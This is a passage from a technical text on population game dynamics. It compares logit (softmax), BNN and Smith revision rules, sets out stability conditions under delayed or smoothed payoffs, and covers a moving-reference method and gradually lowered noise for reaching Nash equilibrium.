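The factor of two comes from the estimate for the logarithm, whose slope is close to 1 only at shares close to 1. When one share changes, others must change in the opposite direction, and they cannot all be close to 1. We get a better estimate by writing the sum in dS/dt as D(x‖L) + D(L‖x). By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least (Σ|V_i|)², which is at least 2|V|² because the velocities sum to zero. The surplus in a population of size 1 is therefore 2η, and the condition becomes η > M/2, the same bound that the distance between paths gave earlier. This bound is exact for the two standards and for the two crowded roads, where η = 1/2 is the level above which no delay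 matters.

The same factor appears in machine learning, where the logit formula is called softmax. Nair (2025) notes in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that researchers usually assume the choice probabilities can change by as much as the inputs, here F/η. Nair proves that they change by at most half as much under a family of distance measures.

The improved condition can still require a much larger η than necessary when payoffs are steep only in a few places. Park and colleagues simulate agents who choose among three tasks, each of which pays almost nothing until about a fifth of the population works on it. The reward then rises steeply, with a slope of almost 25, and falls again as the task becomes crowded. At η = 0.01, the even split among the three tasks is stable and has the highest average reward, but three worse states are also stable. At η = 25 only the even split remains, as the theorem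 guarantees, but solving the rest-point equations shows that the worse states already disappear at η ≈ 0.91.

### Stability against accuracy

The even split among tasks is both a Nash equilibrium and a logit equilibrium at every noise level, so extra noise does not move the rest point there. In most games it does. Park and Leonard's main example has two populations of commuters with three routes each, and delay on every link is proportional to traffic. At the Nash equilibrium, 11 percent of each population takes the middle route, which shares a link with the other population, and every trip has a total delay of 1.22. With payoffs reported one unit of time late, the logit dynamic oscillates at noise level η = 0.1. At η = 4.5 it converges, but 31 percent take the middle route and the average trip delay is 1.31.

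Raising the noise level η helps meet the stability condition η > M/2, but it also raises the earlier bound on lost payoffs, η log n. If players use just enough noise to guarantee stability, the best strategy's payoff may still exceed the average by up to (M/2)·log n.

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, find the same conflict in a related model. Each strategy has a score z_i that accumulates its payoffs and gradually forgets them:

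dz_i/dt = −a·z_i + k·F_i(x).

Players choose strategy i with probability proportional to exp(z_i/τ), where τ is the softmax temperature. At rest, z_i = kF_i/a, so the state is a logit equilibrium with noise level η = aτ/k. Lowering the temperature reduces η and therefore the bound on the payoff loss, η log n. But Abdelraouf and colleagues can guarantee local stability only if η exceeds a constant L, which measures the combined sensitivity of payoffs and choices. For the two equal standards, L is 1/2.

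This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Near a strict Nash equilibrium, such as everyone using the same standard, less noise improves both accuracy and stability, even with delay. Accuracy and stability conflict mainly at mixed equilibria, where a small payoff difference can redirect many players.

### Rules that rest at Nash equilibrium

Other revision rules have no distortion because switching stops exactly when no one can gain by it. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) rule, players switch to strategies that pay more than the population average, at a rate proportional to the excess. Under the Smith rule, which Michael Smith proposed in 1984 for traffic, a player compares their own strategy with one alternative and, if the alternative pays more, switches at a rate proportional to the gain. The Smith rule is one of the pairwise comparison rules, in which players switch to a strategy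 only if it pays more than their own.

| Rule | What a reviser must know | Velocity | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | the payoffs of all strategies | smooth | 2η |
| BNN | a candidate's payoff and the population average | continuous, with kinks | none |
| Smith | their own payoff and one other | continuous, with kinks | none |

The kinks occur where a gain changes from negative to positive. The velocities still satisfy a Lipschitz condition, so paths are unique.

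In the Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting always pays 1 more, the share of cooperators falls as exp(−t) under the Smith rule if everyone starts by cooperating. Under BNN it falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + t), because the excess payoff to defecting shrinks as more people defect. BNN takes 19 units of time to reach 5 percent, while the Smith rule takes three. Both shares go to zero, whereas the logit dynamic at η = 0.5 settles at 11.9 percent.

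In contractive games without delay, the BNN and Smith rules both converge to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting state. Park and colleagues prove this with functions that play the same role as S. For BNN, the function is half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs. For the Smith rule, it is the sum of squared gains from switching, weighted by the share of players who could make each switch. When there are many Nash equilibria, the theorem does not show convergence to a particular one, whereas the logit dynamic has a single rest point.

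Park and colleagues also show that neither rule ever has a positive surplus, which matters when payoffs depend on the past. In zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, the Smith velocity near the centre is the vector of reported payoffs, with no direct pull back to the centre, so any amount of smoothing makes the centre unstable. At λ = 1, small displacements grow like exp(t/2) under the Smith rule, while the centre remains stable under logit for η above 0.289. On the two crowded roads, the Smith rule is stable for delays up to π/2 ≈ 1.57, a higher limit than logit has at η = 0.2, but logit at η = 1/2 is stable for any delay.

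Memory does less harm in potential games. If the payoffs are linear and the potential is concave, smoothing creates no deficit, and the BNN and Smith rules still reach Nash equilibrium. Smoothing can even help, as in a simulation by Park and colleagues where electricity customers choose how much to cut their consumption in response to a price signal with random disturbances. Under the Smith rule, smoothing filtered out some of the disturbances, and the population settled closer to the Nash equilibrium at a lower total cost.

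Players may also anticipate payoffs by extrapolating recent trends. In a simulated congestion game, this made the BNN rule converge faster. But in a coordination game, it can increase the deficit, because a standard that is gaining users looks even better than it is.

Outside contractive games, requiring a rule to rest exactly at Nash equilibrium can prevent stability. Abdelraouf and colleagues study rules that accumulate payoffs as the replicator dynamic does and add a filtered signal of past payoffs, which can represent memory or prediction. In their example, the payoff matrix has rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2), and the uniform state is a Nash equilibrium. A small shift from strategy 2 to strategy 1 raises the payoff of strategy 1 and lowers that of strategy 2, which encourages further shifts in the same direction. They prove that no stable filter of this kind can make the equilibrium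 stable. The logit dynamic makes it stable when η is above 1.

### A reference state that moves

Park and Leonard look for a rule that keeps the logit surplus but has no lasting distortion. Entropy draws choices toward the uniform distribution. They replace it with a pull toward a reference state θ, so that the reviser maximises

Σ y_i p_i − η Σ y_i log(y_i/θ_i).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of y from θ. In the solution, strategy i has probability proportional to θ_i·exp(p_i/η), which is the logit rule if θ is uniform. When all payoffs are equal, as they are at an interior Nash equilibrium, players choose according to θ, so the equilibrium is a rest point if θ is set equal to it. For any fixed θ, the surplus is the same as for logit, because the reference θ adds only a linear term to the cost.

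No one knows the Nash equilibrium in advance, so the players find it in rounds. They keep the reference θ fixed until the population has almost stopped changing, then reset θ to the current state and repeat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(−1/η). At η = 0.5, starting from a uniform reference, the share of cooperators is 11.9 percent after the first round, 1.8 percent after the second and 0.25 percent after the third. In this example, k rounds lead to the logit equilibrium with noise η/k, but the population never has to respond as sharply as it would at that noise level.

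The proof for contractive games measures the divergence of a Nash equilibrium x* from the reference. Suppose a round starts at θ and ends exactly at its rest point θ′. There, F_i(θ′) equals η log(θ′_i/θ_i) plus a constant. Since the game is contractive and x* is a Nash equilibrium, Σ (θ′_i − x*_i)F_i(θ′) is at most zero. Substituting for F_i gives

D(x*‖θ′) ≤ D(x*‖θ) − D(θ′‖θ).

Every round therefore brings the reference closer to x*, unless the reference no longer moves. Park and Leonard allow rounds to end slightly early, which still guarantees half of this progress. They prove convergence to Nash equilibrium with delayed or smoothed payoffs if the game is strictly contractive, or if it is contractive and has a Nash equilibrium with all strategies in use. (The Prisoner's Dilemma meets neither condition, although the method works there.)

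The rule converges slowly. In the commuting example with η = 4.5, if every round runs to its rest point, the share on the middle route is still 20 percent after ten rounds, compared with 11 percent at the Nash equilibrium. Park and Leonard recommend the smallest η that satisfies the stability condition. Finding it requires a good estimate of the payoffs' sensitivity. They use the sensitivity to all changes in traffic, which is about 4.2, but the sensitivity to changes that keep each population's size fixed is only 2.5. Using the lower figure and a surplus of 2η, any η above 1.25 is enough. At η = 1.3, ten rounds bring the share down to 13 percent.

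The rule also requires players to know bounds on the delay and on the payoffs' sensitivity, and to all reset the reference to the current state at the same moment. Park and Leonard give an algorithm in which neighbours in a communication network agree on that moment without a central controller, but the players must wait for the agreement to spread through the network. In simulations with 1,000 agents per population, the state reached the Nash equilibrium apart from small random fluctuations.

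Resetting the reference continuously would avoid this problem but lose the benefit. If θ always equals x, the rule becomes a form of imitation. In zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, small displacements from the centre then rotate without growing or shrinking to first order, as under the replicator dynamic.

### Lowering the noise over time

A simpler idea is to keep the logit rule and lower η gradually to zero. Logit equilibria then approach Nash equilibria, as Cianfanelli and Como note, but the population must also keep up with the rest point as it moves.

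In contractive games without delay, it does. When η changes, the Lyapunov function Λ gains an extra rate of change equal to dη/dt times the difference between the entropies of L(x) and x. This difference is at most log n in size, so for one population

dΛ/dt ≤ −Λ + |dη/dt|·log n.

If the noise η falls smoothly to zero, its total change is finite, and Λ therefore goes to zero. The gap between the best and the average payoff is at most Λ + η log n, so it vanishes too, and the population approaches the set of Nash equilibria. The noise can fall quickly or slowly, but it must keep falling for the accuracy to keep improving.

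Lowering the noise η removes the surplus. On the two crowded roads with a delay of 1, the even split becomes unstable when η drops below 0.22, and drivers start to oscillate. In rock–paper–scissors with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, the population starts to cycle below η = 1/6 even without delay. Park and Leonard's rule avoids the oscillation on the roads because η stays high while the reference moves, but its convergence theorem does not cover this rock–paper–scissors game, which is not contractive.

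When a game has several strict equilibria, lowering the noise slowly from a high level also selects one of them, though not always the best. With payoffs (x_1, 2x_2), the population ends up on the better standard. In the earlier effort game, however, it stays near effort 2, although everyone would earn more at effort 3.
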